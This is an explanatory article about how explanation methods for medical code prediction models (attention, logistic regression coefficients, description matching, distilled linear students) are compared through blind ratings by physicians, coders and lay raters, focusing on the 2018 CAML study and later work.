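# Blind clinician ratings of explanations for medical text classifiers

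## Medical code prediction and what counts as an explanation

Medical coding turns a patient's record into standard labels for diagnoses and procedures. These labels, or medical codes, come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and hospitals need them for billing, statistics and research. Researchers have tried to automate coding since the 1990s, and current models propose codes from the text of a hospital note. The person approving a proposed code will want to know which words in the note support it. Several methods can pick out these words, but they often disagree. One way to choose among the methods is to show a clinician their excerpts side by side, without saying which method produced which, and ask which excerpt best supports the code.

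### From a note to a list of codes

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary. Here is an invented one, cut down to a few lines:

> A 74-year-old woman came in after three days of vomiting. Creatinine 3.1 on arrival, baseline 0.9. AKI, likely prerenal, resolved with IV fluids. Telemetry showed atrial fibrillation, and she went home on warfarin.

AKI stands for acute kidney injury, and creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Under ICD-9, the ninth revision of the classification, the note's codes are 584.9 (acute kidney failure, unspecified) and 427.31 (atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm).

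Real summaries are much longer. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) trained their model on summaries that averaged 1,485 words and had about 16 codes each, out of 8,922 in the data. Most codes are also rare. In *Bridging the Version Gap*, Liu and Nguyen (2026) counted 26,085 distinct codes in a newer ICD-10 collection, of which 18,143 occur fewer than ten times.

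The usual model makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each of thousands of codes, computing a probability for each and proposing those above some threshold. Each code therefore has its own explanation, since different words in the note above support 584.9 and 427.31. Many models build in this separation through label-wise attention, a layer that gives every word a separate weight for each possible code. Liu and Nguyen still use it in 2026.

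Another approach is to train a language model to write out the supporting passage and then the code, as in *From Documents to Spans* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Choosing from the full list of about 70,000 ICD-10 codes, that model reached F1 scores of 57 and 67 percent on two sets of expert-coded records (F1 balances missed codes against false ones). It beat every system it was compared with, but a person would still have many codes to correct. Even a single wrong code in a case sends a human coder back to the note (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025, *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows*), where a good excerpt could shorten the search.

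### The MIMIC databases

Most research on the task uses records from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The records are released as a database called MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard et al., 2016) describes the third version, which covers 38,597 adults treated in intensive care between 2001 and 2012. The curators removed names and addresses and shifted all dates into the future. Any researcher can get the data for free after taking a course on protecting research participants and signing a data use agreement. MIMIC-IV covers admissions from 2008 onward and includes ICD-10 codes as well as the older ICD-9 ones.

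MIMIC-IV is popular largely because of its size. Gan and colleagues compare its 331,675 admissions with the 978 and 1,000 in two other public collections. Free access also contributes, because different groups can train on the same notes and compare results directly.

The codes are less reliable than their wide use suggests. Hospital staff recorded them mainly for billing, and nobody checked them a second time. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, estimated that the most frequent codes in MIMIC-III were under-coded by up to 35 percent, so a model that proposes a code absent from the record may be right. Zhang and colleagues point out that coders also based some MIMIC-IV codes on notes that the database does not include, which leaves nothing in the discharge summary to support them. Both problems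 affect rating studies. A clinician may reject every excerpt for a code because the note contains no evidence for it, not because the explanation methods failed.

### Four ways to score words

An attribution method scores each word of the input by its influence on a prediction. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) sort the methods for neural networks by whether they use attention, use gradients or perturb the input. Linear models don't need these methods because their coefficients already serve as scores.

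Attention weights are the easiest explanations to obtain. A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words. For each code, label-wise attention spreads weights that sum to one over the document, and the model predicts the code from the weighted average of these lists. The weights then serve as the explanation. However, the numbers at one position can carry information from another, so a large weight on a comma may reflect the "AKI" next to it. Edin and colleagues found that attention often favoured punctuation and other marks without meaning.

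In a linear model such as logistic regression, every word has one coefficient for each code, and the model adds up the coefficients of the words it finds. To see how much "prerenal" contributed to 584.9, we can look up its coefficient. But the model is cruder because it ignores word order, so "atrial fibrillation" counts just as much in "no sign of atrial fibrillation". Linear models can also approximate more complicated ones. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) fitted one linear model per code to the predictions of a neural network and took its explanations from the linear models.

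A gradient measures how fast the predicted probability changes when the numbers that represent a word shift very slightly. The simplest gradient method scores a word by multiplying the gradient by those numbers. Its known weakness is that when the probability is already close to 1, a slight shift in even the decisive word hardly changes it, so the word gets a low score. Integrated gradients address this by starting from a blank text and moving in small steps toward the real note, adding up the gradients along the way, so that the sum includes the steps where the probability rose.

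Perturbation methods change the text and measure how the output changes. Occlusion hides one word at a time. If the probability of 584.9 falls from 0.94 to 0.58 when "AKI" is hidden, the word scores 0.36. If the note mentions AKI twice, hiding one mention may change almost nothing, even though the model depends on the pair. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides many random sets of words, records the probability each time, and fits a small linear model to the results. Its coefficients are the words' scores, which apply only to that note. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. A word's score is its average contribution across all possible combinations of the other words. A summary of 1,485 words has far too many combinations to try, so KernelSHAP estimates the scores with a regression like LIME's.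 LIME and KernelSHAP are still slow on long notes. Edin and colleagues needed around 45 minutes on a powerful graphics processor to explain a single example with them, so they tested these methods on only one trained model.

Language models that quote their evidence fall outside these families because they don't score individual words. The quotation is part of the text the model generates, and the quoted passage may or may not have influenced the choice of code. A clinician can still rate the quotation like any other excerpt.

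### From scores to a snippet

Reading 1,485 scores is impractical, so researchers running a rating study reduce them to a snippet, a short excerpt of the note offered as the explanation for one predicted code. Mullenbach and colleagues took the four consecutive words with the highest score and added five words on either side for context, fourteen words in all.

Suppose a linear model gives these invented coefficients for 584.9: "AKI" 2.1, "prerenal" 1.4, "resolved" 0.3, "likely" and "baseline" 0.1 each, "with" zero. The phrase "AKI likely prerenal resolved" adds up to 3.9. Sliding the window one word to the left gives "baseline AKI likely prerenal", at 3.7, and one word to the right gives "likely prerenal resolved with", at 1.8. The peak is at 3.9, and with its context the snippet reads:

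> vomiting creatinine on arrival baseline **AKI likely prerenal resolved** with IV fluids telemetry showed

Mullenbach and colleagues deleted every token without a letter in it before training, so the creatinine values "3.1" and "0.9" would never have reached the model or the reader. The snippet also shows only the highest-scoring passage and the words around it. If a method sensibly spreads its scores over three separate passages, the clinician sees only one of them, while a mediocre method can get a better rating when the surrounding words happen to contain the diagnosis. Clinicians are therefore rating both the attribution method and the rule for cutting the snippet.

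### Plausible, faithful, useful

An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it is to a person who knows the subject. Its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's prediction. Wood-Doughty and colleagues note that a long list of numerical features may describe the calculation exactly but mean nothing to a reader, while a neat summary in plain English may have no connection with the calculation. Judging plausibility takes human opinion, but researchers usually estimate faithfulness by testing the model itself, for example by deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the prediction changes.

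Usefulness is separate from both. A patient might take warfarin, a blood thinner, for a clot in the leg. Her heart rhythm is normal, but the family history in her note records that her mother had atrial fibrillation. The model has learned that patients on warfarin tend to have atrial fibrillation, and it wrongly proposes 427.31. One method returns a snippet around "warfarin", which is faithful but poor support for the code. Another method returns "atrial fibrillation" from the family history, in a window that happens to start just after "her mother had". That snippet looks like excellent support for the code, but the model didn't base its prediction on it.

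A hurried reviewer who sees the family history snippet may well approve the wrong code. Edin and colleagues warn of this danger and therefore want researchers to put faithfulness ahead of plausibility. The unconvincing "warfarin" snippet is more useful here because it prompts the reviewer to doubt the code. An explanation can also be both plausible and faithful without being useful. For example, a snippet pointing to "atrial fibrillation" saves no time if the summary opens with a list of diagnoses and that one is first.

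Studies often ask clinicians whether an explanation is informative or would help them. Their answers measure judged usefulness, and people can be wrong about what helps them. To find out whether explanations help reviewers work faster or make fewer mistakes, a study has to measure their speed and errors.

### Where blind rating fits among evaluations

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed a scheme that researchers still use to sort evaluations of explanations. It has three levels:

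| Level | Who takes part | What it would look like in medical coding |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts on the real task, or part of it | Coders work through notes with and without snippets, while researchers record errors and time |
| Human-grounded | People, possibly lay people, on a simplified task | Raters pick the better of two snippets |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A program computes a score that stands in for quality |

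Blind snippet rating sits mostly at the human-grounded level. Doshi-Velez and Kim explicitly place the choice between two explanations at this level and call it a "basic face-validity test made quantitative". The application-grounded level, which is higher, includes experts who perform a simpler or partial version of the real task, but physicians who compare snippets perform no part of coding. The code is already given, and they neither assign nor reject it, so there are no errors to count. Their expertise makes the judgement better informed, but the rating is still not a trial of the tool.

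Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) reached a similar conclusion about their own work in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. They interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about three kinds of explanation for a heart failure warning system. They had aimed for an application-grounded study but described it more modestly because the system was not yet in use and the participants were not doing their actual job. Even this much contact with clinicians is unusual. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 studies of explainable AI in cardiology, in which nearly half did not evaluate their explanations and only 11 percent relied on feedback from health professionals.

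The less demanding levels of evaluation are useful if their results predict results at the more demanding levels. Doshi-Velez and Kim treat that link as an open problem. For snippets, the question is whether the method clinicians prefer is also the one that helps someone code a note correctly.

### Who does the rating

The rater may be a physician, a professional coder (trained and employed to assign codes, but usually not a clinician) or a lay person. These groups read a snippet with different jobs in mind. In the American workflow that Gan and colleagues describe, the attending doctor writes the discharge summary, and a coder then assigns codes from the record and puts them in order. Software groups the codes into a category with a fixed payment rate, which usually depends most on the main diagnosis. Auditors may check the result later, and insurers may treat some errors as fraud.

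A physician will therefore tend to ask whether the patient had the condition, while a coder has to ask whether the record entitles the hospital to this code rather than a closely related one. In the kidney injury example, a snippet showing a creatinine of 3.1 against a baseline of 0.9 would persuade most physicians by itself. It would not satisfy a coder, because American coding guidelines base a diagnosis code on the treating clinician's statement that the condition exists, rather than on laboratory values alone. The coder needs the passage where the doctor wrote "AKI", and will also look for any mention of tubular necrosis, a form of kidney damage that has its own code, 584.5. A physician and a coder could therefore reasonably disagree about which of the two snippets is the better explanation.

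Lay raters cost less than clinicians and are easier to find in large numbers. They can match a snippet containing "atrial fibrillation" to the code of that name, but they will probably miss that "irregularly irregular rhythm, no P waves" describes the same condition. They are therefore likely to favour whichever method selects snippets containing the words of the code's title.

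## The 2018 physician rating of attention against three baselines

Mullenbach and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology devoted most of their 2018 paper to predicting codes accurately, but they also tested whether the passages their model weighted most heavily would make sense to a doctor. They took 100 predicted codes, extracted a snippet for each code with each of four methods, hid the methods' names, and asked a physician which snippets explained the code. Their proposed attention mechanism performed about as well as a simple word match that uses no model.

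### How CAML predicts a code

Their model is CAML (Convolutional Attention for Multi-Label classification). It first replaces each word of the note with a list of 100 numbers, chosen so that words with similar uses have similar lists. It then makes its prediction in four steps.

The first step is a convolution, which summarises short stretches of text. A filter is a set of weights that multiplies the numbers of several neighbouring words and adds up the results. CAML has 50 filters, each ten words wide, and slides them along the note one word at a time. At each position n this gives a list of 50 numbers, hₙ:

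> hₙ = g(W · (xₙ, …, xₙ₊₉) + c)

Here x stands for the lists of numbers that represent the words, W for the filter weights and c for constants that the model learns. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the model in *Parameter Selection* and reported that g is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1.

In the second step, CAML decides how much each position matters for a given code. Every code has its own list of 50 numbers, u. Multiplying u with hₙ entry by entry and adding up gives the position a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

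> sₙ = u · hₙ
>
> αₙ = exp(sₙ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

The third step uses these weights to average the positions into one summary of the note for that code. The fourth multiplies the summary by another list of learned numbers, β, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability with the sigmoid function:

> v = Σₙ αₙ hₙ
>
> p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β · v + b)))

A toy example shows how two codes can depend on different parts of one note. It reduces the invented discharge summary with acute kidney injury and atrial fibrillation to three positions and two filters. The vector u is (4, −1) for 584.9, the kidney code, and (−2, 4) for 427.31, the heart rhythm code.

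| Position | h | Score for 584.9 | Weight for 584.9 | Score for 427.31 | Weight for 427.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around "vomiting" | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.02 |
| Around "AKI" | (0.9, −0.3) | 3.9 | 0.96 | −3.0 | 0.00 |
| Around "atrial fibrillation" | (−0.4, 0.8) | −2.4 | 0.00 | 4.0 | 0.98 |

For 584.9, the weighted average v is (0.87, −0.28), almost the same as the numbers for the passage around "AKI". If β is (3, −2) and b is −1, the total is about 2.2 and the probability is 0.90. The explanation for 584.9 would be the passage around "AKI", because that passage has the largest weight.

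The attention weights enter the calculation before β, so a position with a large weight can push the probability up or down depending on β, and the weight alone doesn't show which. This matters for the comparison because the rules for the two other models account for the sign of the effect.

### How each method picks its four words

Mullenbach and colleagues used four-word phrases because they thought a human reader would mark a passage of about that length. For CAML, they selected the position with the largest attention weight for the code.

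The second method explains a plainer convolutional neural network, which they call simply the CNN. It has no attention. Each of its 500 filters keeps only the highest value it reaches anywhere in the note, a step known as max-pooling, and the same 500 values then serve for every code. To find the important phrase, the rule looks up where each filter reached its highest value. A phrase's importance for a code is the sum of the code's output weights for all the filters that peaked there:

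> importance of position i = Σ βⱼ, over all filters j whose maximum is at i

If two filters with weights 0.8 and 0.5 peak at the same phrase and no others do, the phrase scores 1.3. The rule adds the weights without multiplying them by the filters' values, so a filter that responded weakly counts as much as one that responded strongly.

The third method, logistic regression, adds up the code's coefficients for the words in each four-word phrase and picks the phrase with the highest total. In the earlier example, "AKI likely prerenal resolved" totaled 3.9.

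The fourth method compares each phrase with the official description of the code, such as "Systolic heart failure, unspecified", and picks the phrase that resembles it most. It first reduces words to their stems, so that "failing" and "failed" count as the same word. Each stem gets a weight called idf (inverse document frequency), which is high for words that few documents contain and close to zero for words like "is". The similarity between phrase and description is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights. If no word repeats, this works out as:

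> similarity = (sum of squared weights of the shared words) / (length of phrase × length of description)

The "length" of a text here is the square root of the sum of its squared word weights. If several phrases tie, the method selects the first one in the note. It needs only the note, the description and the word counts, with no trained classifier.

### The rating task and the counts

For each of the 100 codes, the physician saw the code, its description and a fourteen-word snippet from each of the four methods. He selected every snippet that he thought adequately explained the presence of the code. He could select all four or none, and could mark any he selected as "highly informative".

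| Method | Model it explains | Informative (of 100) | Highly informative (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code description similarity | None | 48 | 20 |
| Attention | CAML | 46 | 22 |
| Logistic regression coefficients | Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Max-pooling | CNN | 36 | 13 |

Mullenbach and colleagues don't state whether the "informative" column includes the snippets marked "highly informative". Their instructions suggest that it does, since the physician first selected the adequate snippets and then picked the best of them. The "informative" column adds up to 171 of 400 snippets, or 43 percent, and the two columns together add up to 244, or 61 percent. Wood-Doughty and colleagues, who later obtained the ratings and reanalysed them, put the share of snippets with either mark at 42 percent. *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola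 and Dredze, 2022), a later version of their work, gives 45 percent. Both figures are close to 43 percent, which fits only if "highly informative" is a subset of "informative".

The ranking depends on whether the first column includes the snippets counted in the second. If the columns are separate, attention and the description method tie at a total of 68. If the first includes the second, the description method leads by two on acceptable snippets, attention leads by two on very good ones, and the physician rejected 54 of the 100 attention snippets.

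### The heart failure case

Mullenbach and colleagues print three examples, and the most instructive is one that their own model lost. The code is 428.20, systolic heart failure, in which the heart's main pumping chamber contracts too weakly. The four-word phrases are in bold:

| Method | Snippet | Physician's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | "no mitral valve prolapse moderate **to severe mitral regurgitation** is seen the tricuspid valve" | None |
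| Code description similarity | "is seen the estimated pulmonary **artery systolic pressure is** normal there is no pericardial" | None |
| Max-pooling | "and suggested starting hydralazine imdur **continue aspirin arg admitted** at baseline cr appears patient" | None |
| Logistic regression coefficients | "anticoagulation monitored on tele pump **systolic dysfunction with ef** of seen on recent echo" | Highly informative |

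The logistic regression snippet comes closest to stating the diagnosis. "Systolic dysfunction" means the heart contracts poorly, and "ef" is the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that a heart chamber pumps out with each beat. The number after "ef of" is missing because the researchers deleted all purely numerical tokens, but the physician was satisfied without it. A professional coder might have hesitated because the snippet mentions a dysfunction, not heart failure.

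CAML's snippet describes a leaking mitral valve. Leaking valves are common in failing hearts, so a model could well learn to associate the two, and attention may have correctly identified words that CAML used. But a leaking valve doesn't establish heart failure, and the physician was judging whether the snippet supported the code. We can tell from his rejection that the snippet was implausible, but not whether it was faithful.

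The description method went wrong for a more mechanical reason. Its phrase shares "systolic" with the description, but in the note the word belongs to a normal blood pressure reading. The better phrase, "systolic dysfunction with ef", also contains "systolic". An example with invented weights shows why it scored lower: 2 for "systolic", "dysfunction" and "ef", 1 for "artery", 0.7 for "pressure", and 0.1 for "is" and "with". The other words in the description are "heart", with a weight of 1, "failure", with 1.5, and "unspecified", with 3. The blood pressure phrase then has a similarity of 0.42 and the better phrase only 0.29. Both share exactly one word with the description, but the better phrase also contains "dysfunction" and "ef", and the formula penalises a phrase for rarer, more informative words that the description lacks.

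The other two examples show the same weakness. For 934.1, a foreign body in the main bronchus (one of the two large airways), the description method matched "body" and returned "your body maintain your" from a sentence about blood pressure. Attention returned "large mucus plug on", which the physician marked as highly informative. For 442.84, an aneurysm of an abdominal artery, the description method returned "artery history of present", which spans the end of one passage and the start of the next. Attention and logistic regression returned the same snippet as each other, which the physician marked as informative.

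The physician accepted 48 of the description method's snippets over the whole set, more than for any other method, but none in the three printed examples. The examples illustrate well how the methods fail, but they give a misleading impression of how often they do.

### A baseline that explains no model

The description method would return the same snippet whichever model had predicted the code, or even if a clerk had entered the code by mistake, so it cannot explain a prediction in any ordinary sense. It still did as well as attention, which shows that the physician's ratings did not measure how well a snippet explained the model's prediction. He had the code's description in front of him and was asked whether each snippet supported it. A method that searches the note for the words of the description is well suited to this task and can score highly without any information about how the model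 works.

A word search that finds the evidence for a code may be enough for someone who has to approve it, as long as the code is right. When the code is wrong, the search still returns whatever text looks most like the description, as in the earlier family history example. The physician rated only how well each snippet supported the code, so the 46 acceptable attention snippets are not evidence that attention shows how CAML reached its predictions.

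The comparison also favored the description method somewhat. For about 12 percent of the note-and-code pairs in the test set, no phrase in the note had any similarity to the description. A note that always abbreviates "hypertension" to "HTN", for example, has no match for the full word. Mullenbach and colleagues excluded these pairs, which they say gives the baseline an "unfair" advantage.

A rough calculation indicates the size of this advantage. Suppose 12 of every 100 sampled codes had been of this kind, and the description method, with nothing to show, scored zero on them. Its score would drop from 48 to about 42, which is 48 percent of the remaining 88. Attention would get about 40 from the same 88, so it would need only two acceptable snippets among the 12 harder cases to catch up. It might well have managed more, because a neural network can learn from thousands of notes that "HTN"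 goes with the hypertension code. On this estimate, attention would probably have finished ahead of the description method, though not far ahead unless it did very well on the harder cases. However, the 12 percent refers to the whole test set, and the share among predicted codes could be different.

### Four methods, three models

In the rest of the comparison, each method explained a different model: attention explained CAML, the max-pooling rule explained the CNN, and the coefficients explained the logistic regression. The 46 to 36 lead of attention snippets over CNN snippets could therefore mean that attention is a better way to explain a network, that CAML had learned better associations than the CNN, or both.

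On the full set of 8,922 codes, CAML had an F1 score of about 0.54, the CNN 0.42 and logistic regression 0.27. But the physician preferred logistic regression's snippets to the CNN's, by 41 to 36, so a better model doesn't always give better snippets. One possible reason is that the CNN's extraction rule ignores how strongly the filters responded. A different rule might have found better phrases in the same network. Another is that logistic regression attaches its coefficients directly to words, so its top phrase nearly always contains a word with a strong link to the code.

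The physician rated two networks with particular settings, so the result may not carry over to attention and max-pooling in general. Mullenbach and colleagues tuned both networks to get as many correct codes as possible among the eight most confident predictions, without considering explanations, and this led to filters ten words wide for CAML and four words wide for the CNN. Liu and colleagues showed that tuning can change which of these two models is more accurate. On a smaller task with only the 50 most frequent codes, Mullenbach and colleagues had reused the settings from the full task, and the CNN came out slightly ahead, with an F1 of 0.625 against 0.614. When Liu and colleagues tuned both models for the smaller task, CAML led by 0.684 to 0.659. They compared only accuracy, so their result doesn't show that the snippet ratings would also change.

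Mullenbach and colleagues also don't say which model predicted the 100 "predicted codes". If it was CAML, as seems likely, the sample probably included codes that the CNN or the logistic regression would not have predicted, so some of their snippets "explain" decisions those models never made. The logistic regression rule returns the phrase with the highest total of coefficients, even if that total is low. To compare attention with other explanation methods, one would have to apply them all to CAML.

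### What the published account leaves out

The paper refers to the physician as "he" but gives no other personal details, such as his specialty, his experience or whether he was independent of the research team. In *Multimodal Machine Learning for Automated ICD Coding* (2018), three practising physicians with 15, 22 and 32 years of experience independently marked the evidence for 25 samples from five codes. Their markings of the text overlapped little. For each pair of physicians, the number of words both marked, divided by the number either marked, was between 0.18 and 0.35. They disagreed partly because one physician tended to mark whole sentences and the other two keywords. Accepting or rejecting a ready-made snippet is an easier task, and physicians may agree on it more often, but a study with one rater can't show whether they do. A second physician who preferred explicit diagnoses, or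 test results, might have ranked the methods differently.

Hiding the system names removed the most obvious source of bias, but Mullenbach and colleagues don't mention whether they shuffled the order of the snippets. If the attention snippet always came first, the physician could have learned to recognise its position or read it more carefully than the others. The text of a snippet could also reveal which method chose it. A rater who knows that one of the methods is a word search could easily recognise its snippet when it repeats a word from the description in an irrelevant sentence.

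We also don't know how many of the sampled codes were correct. Roughly seven in ten of CAML's eight most confident codes per note matched the hospital's record. If the sample was similar, about 30 of the 100 codes would be missing from the record. Some of those would still be right, because the record is incomplete, but for others the note may have held nothing for any method to find. This would lower all four scores and make 46 out of 100 look worse than it is. It would have helped to know how many codes had all four snippets rejected by the physician, but from the published totals we can only work out that he accepted at least one snippet for between 48 and 100 codes.

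The totals also don't show how often the methods agreed. In the aneurysm example, attention and logistic regression returned the same words, so the case could not favour either method. In their conference talk, Mullenbach and colleagues showed another example, about a perforated gallbladder, in which the four methods returned only three different passages. If such overlaps were frequent, the score differences come from a small number of codes on which the snippets differed.

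Finally, CAML's filters span ten words, so the largest attention weight belongs to a ten-word stretch, and the authors don't explain how they chose a four-word phrase from it. This matters less than one might expect, because the snippet included five words of context on each side of the phrase, making fourteen words in all. If the phrase lies anywhere inside the ten-word stretch, the snippet contains at least nine of the ten words, so the physician saw nearly everything that the largest weight covered. He also saw several words outside that stretch, just as he saw words outside the four-word phrases selected by the other methods.

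### What the authors concluded

Mullenbach and colleagues report that attention had the most "highly informative" snippets and more "informative" ones than the CNN and logistic regression, and they acknowledge that the description method "also performs well". These statements accurately describe the sample, but the lead in highly informative snippets is 22 to 20, which chance could easily produce. Attention's lead over the CNN is larger, at ten informative snippets. Judging how much that lead means requires knowing how often the physician accepted one method's snippet and rejected the other's, and Mullenbach and colleagues did not publish those figures.

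Mullenbach and colleagues make a stronger claim in the abstract, where they write that the physician's evaluation shows that attention "identifies meaningful explanations for each code assignment". "Each" is too strong, because the physician found an adequate explanation for only 46 of 100 codes. In the paper's closing section they call the explanations "satisfactory", which fits only the minority that he accepted. In the talk they claimed an improvement only over the CNN and logistic regression, and added "More experts needed!" on the same slide.

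Later papers have tended to repeat the study's favourable results. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) describes the study as a physician's assessment of how well the models identify highly informative passages, but omits the result for the word search. Wood-Doughty and colleagues write in their 2022 introduction that a clinical expert's evaluation had favoured DR-CAML over several baselines. They note in an appendix that the physician never rated DR-CAML, a variant of CAML that also learns from the code descriptions.

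## Later ratings by physicians and coders, and ratings predicted by a model

Two research groups used the snippet rating after 2018. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, collected thousands of new ratings from professional coders and lay people. Wood-Doughty and colleagues had only the 2018 physician's ratings, so they trained a classifier on them to predict ratings for further methods. Both groups tested explanations from a linear model that imitates a neural network. The coders rejected nine in ten of its snippets, but in the other study its predicted ratings were the highest of the seven methods.

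### A linear copy of a neural network

Distillation trains a simple model, called the student, to imitate a complicated one, called the teacher. Kim and colleagues used RAC (Read, Attend, and Code) as the teacher, which is a transformer, the kind of neural network also used in language models. They fitted a separate linear student for each medical code.

An ordinary logistic regression learns from the hospital's codes, which are either present or absent. The student never sees those codes. It learns to match the teacher's probability p, converted to log-odds:

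> target = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.90 becomes 2.2, 0.60 becomes 0.4 and 0.05 becomes −2.9. The conversion suits a linear model because a sum of coefficients can take any value, while a probability must be between 0 and 1. It also lets the student learn from the size of the teacher's probabilities, since the target is much higher for a note at 0.90 than for one at 0.60. A penalty on large coefficients pushes most of them to zero. To explain a code, Kim and colleagues took the four consecutive words with the highest average coefficient and extracted a snippet in the same fourteen-word format as in 2018.

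The method is practical because the student is small, its coefficients are easy to read, and the teacher needs no attention layer. The student was also fairly accurate, with an F1 score of 46.0 percent on the full set of codes, compared with 58.6 for the teacher and 27.2 for a logistic regression trained on the hospital's codes.

The other explanation came from RAC's own attention. CAML, the 2018 model, learns from scratch which positions in a note matter for a code, whereas RAC converts the code's official description into a list of numbers and compares that list with each position. Kim and colleagues took the attention weights from a slightly retrained RAC with an F1 of 58.8 percent, so the two methods didn't explain exactly the same network. The comparison was still much closer to fair than the one in the 2018 study, where four methods used three very different models.

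### Eight raters and 3,813 codes

Kim and colleagues ran both models on the test set and kept the 3,813 codes that both predicted. The test set has 3,373 notes with about 16 codes each, so they kept little more than one code per note. One would expect two fairly accurate models to agree more often, and the paper doesn't explain the low number. The selection probably also favoured codes with plain evidence in the text, because a simple linear model had to predict them too.

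Each line of the question sheet showed a code, its description and one snippet. The researchers hid the names of the methods and shuffled the order of the two snippets for each code, a precaution that the 2018 paper doesn't mention. Raters marked each snippet as highly informative, informative or irrelevant. Six certified professional coders worked through the sheet part-time over three weeks. Two people without coding experience did the same full-time over two weeks. Managers supervised both groups to keep the marking consistent.

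| Raters | Method | Highly informative | Informative | Irrelevant | Accepted (first two labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six coders | Attention | 1,283 | 1,094 | 1,436 | 62.3% |
| Six coders | Linear student | 145 | 212 | 3,456 | 9.4% |
| Two lay raters | Attention | 1,652 | 1,389 | 772 | 79.8% |
| Two lay raters | Linear student | 865 | 1,318 | 1,630 | 57.3% |

Attention was rated highest in both groups, and with this many snippets chance can't account for the difference. The instructions may have favored it, though. Raters were to mark a snippet as informative if it adequately explained the code, but also if it was merely related to the code's description or close to it in meaning. A method that starts from the description will tend to find such passages. Kim and colleagues didn't include a plain word match with the description, which had done as well as attention in 2018. Including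 it would have shown how much of the 62 percent raters would give to any text resembling the code's title.

### How far coders and lay raters agreed

The example in Kim and colleagues' paper shows how the two groups could differ. The code is 521.00, dental caries, or tooth decay. One method's four-word phrase was "and right heart catheterization" and the other's was "s p exploratory laparotomy", an operation to look inside the abdomen. Neither phrase concerns teeth, but the context added around each one happens to mention dental extractions. A lay rater who sees "dental" in both the code and the snippet may well accept it. A coder knows that dentists also pull teeth for gum disease or before heart surgery, so an extraction doesn't document decay. The paper doesn't give the ratings for this pair.

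Kim and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of snippets that both groups gave a particular label by the number that at least one group gave that label. For attention, this overlap was 39.2 percent for "highly informative" and 18.5 percent for "informative". For the linear student, it was 7.0 and 5.0 percent.

These percentages look dismal, but they depend heavily on how often each group used a label. The lay raters called 865 of the student's snippets highly informative and the coders only 145. Even if the lay raters had included every one of the coders' 145, the overlap would have been just 17 percent. A fairer test is to work back to the number of shared snippets and compare it with the number expected if the two groups had handed out their labels independently:

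| Method and label | Overlap | Snippets shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, highly informative | 39.2% | about 827 | 556 |
| Attention, informative | 18.5% | about 388 | 399 |
| Linear student, highly informative | 7.0% | about 66 | 33 |
| Linear student, informative | 5.0% | about 73 | 73 |

The groups agreed on "highly informative" clearly more often than chance, but on the middle label they agreed no more often than chance. Their judgments of those snippets may still be related. If lay raters are more generous, they will call many snippets "highly informative" that coders call "informative", and use the middle label for snippets that coders reject. The paper doesn't include the full cross-table of labels that would show whether this happened.

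Lay raters in this study preferred attention, as the coders did, but rated the student far too highly. They accepted at least 1,826 of the student's snippets that the coders called irrelevant, nearly half of the total. Attention's lead was 53 percentage points among coders and only 22 among lay raters. This kind of disagreement between raters could easily reverse the ranking of two methods of similar quality, especially if one method often picks passages that share a word with the code's title but don't establish the diagnosis. Lay ratings therefore seem adequate for detecting very large differences but risky for smaller ones.

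Some of the gap may also come from differences between individual raters. With only two lay raters, one generous person would raise the figures a good deal. Kim and colleagues don't report how well raters agreed within each group, so we can't tell how much larger the gap between the groups was than the ordinary disagreement between two coders.

They treat the coders as the standard, even describing the overlap as the lay raters' "consistency (or correctness)". Coders are a less firm standard than this suggests. *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (Kim, 2022), a short overview of the same project, reports that two certified coders assigned codes to hospital notes and matched the hospital's own codes less often than expected. RAC's agreement with the hospital was 3.9 times as high as theirs. RAC had trained on tens of thousands of that hospital's summaries and could learn its coding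 habits, while the coders had no such preparation. Still, if experienced coders differ this much about which codes a note supports, another six might also differ about which snippets are informative and which are irrelevant.

### Ratings without method names

Wood-Doughty and colleagues wanted to add their own linear student models to the 2018 comparison. Mullenbach and colleagues sent them the physician's ratings of the snippets, but the file didn't record which method had produced each snippet or which discharge summary it came from. Wood-Doughty's team used the text to trace 99 of the 100 cases, each to a single summary. They dropped the remaining case because it matched three summaries with duplicated passages.

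To recover the missing names, they rebuilt the logistic regression, the CNN and the word match, and loaded the published weights of CAML. They then had each method score the four snippets the physician had seen for a code, and assigned each method its highest-scoring snippet. For example, if the rebuilt CNN scored the snippet about hydralazine highest, they assigned that snippet and its mark to the CNN.

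The procedure assumes that the rebuilt models behave like the originals, but the match was imperfect. With the published weights, the rebuilt CAML reached an F1 of only 0.30 instead of the reported 0.54, and retraining it from scratch gave 0.02. In six of the 99 cases, the procedure matched a snippet to more methods than could have produced it.

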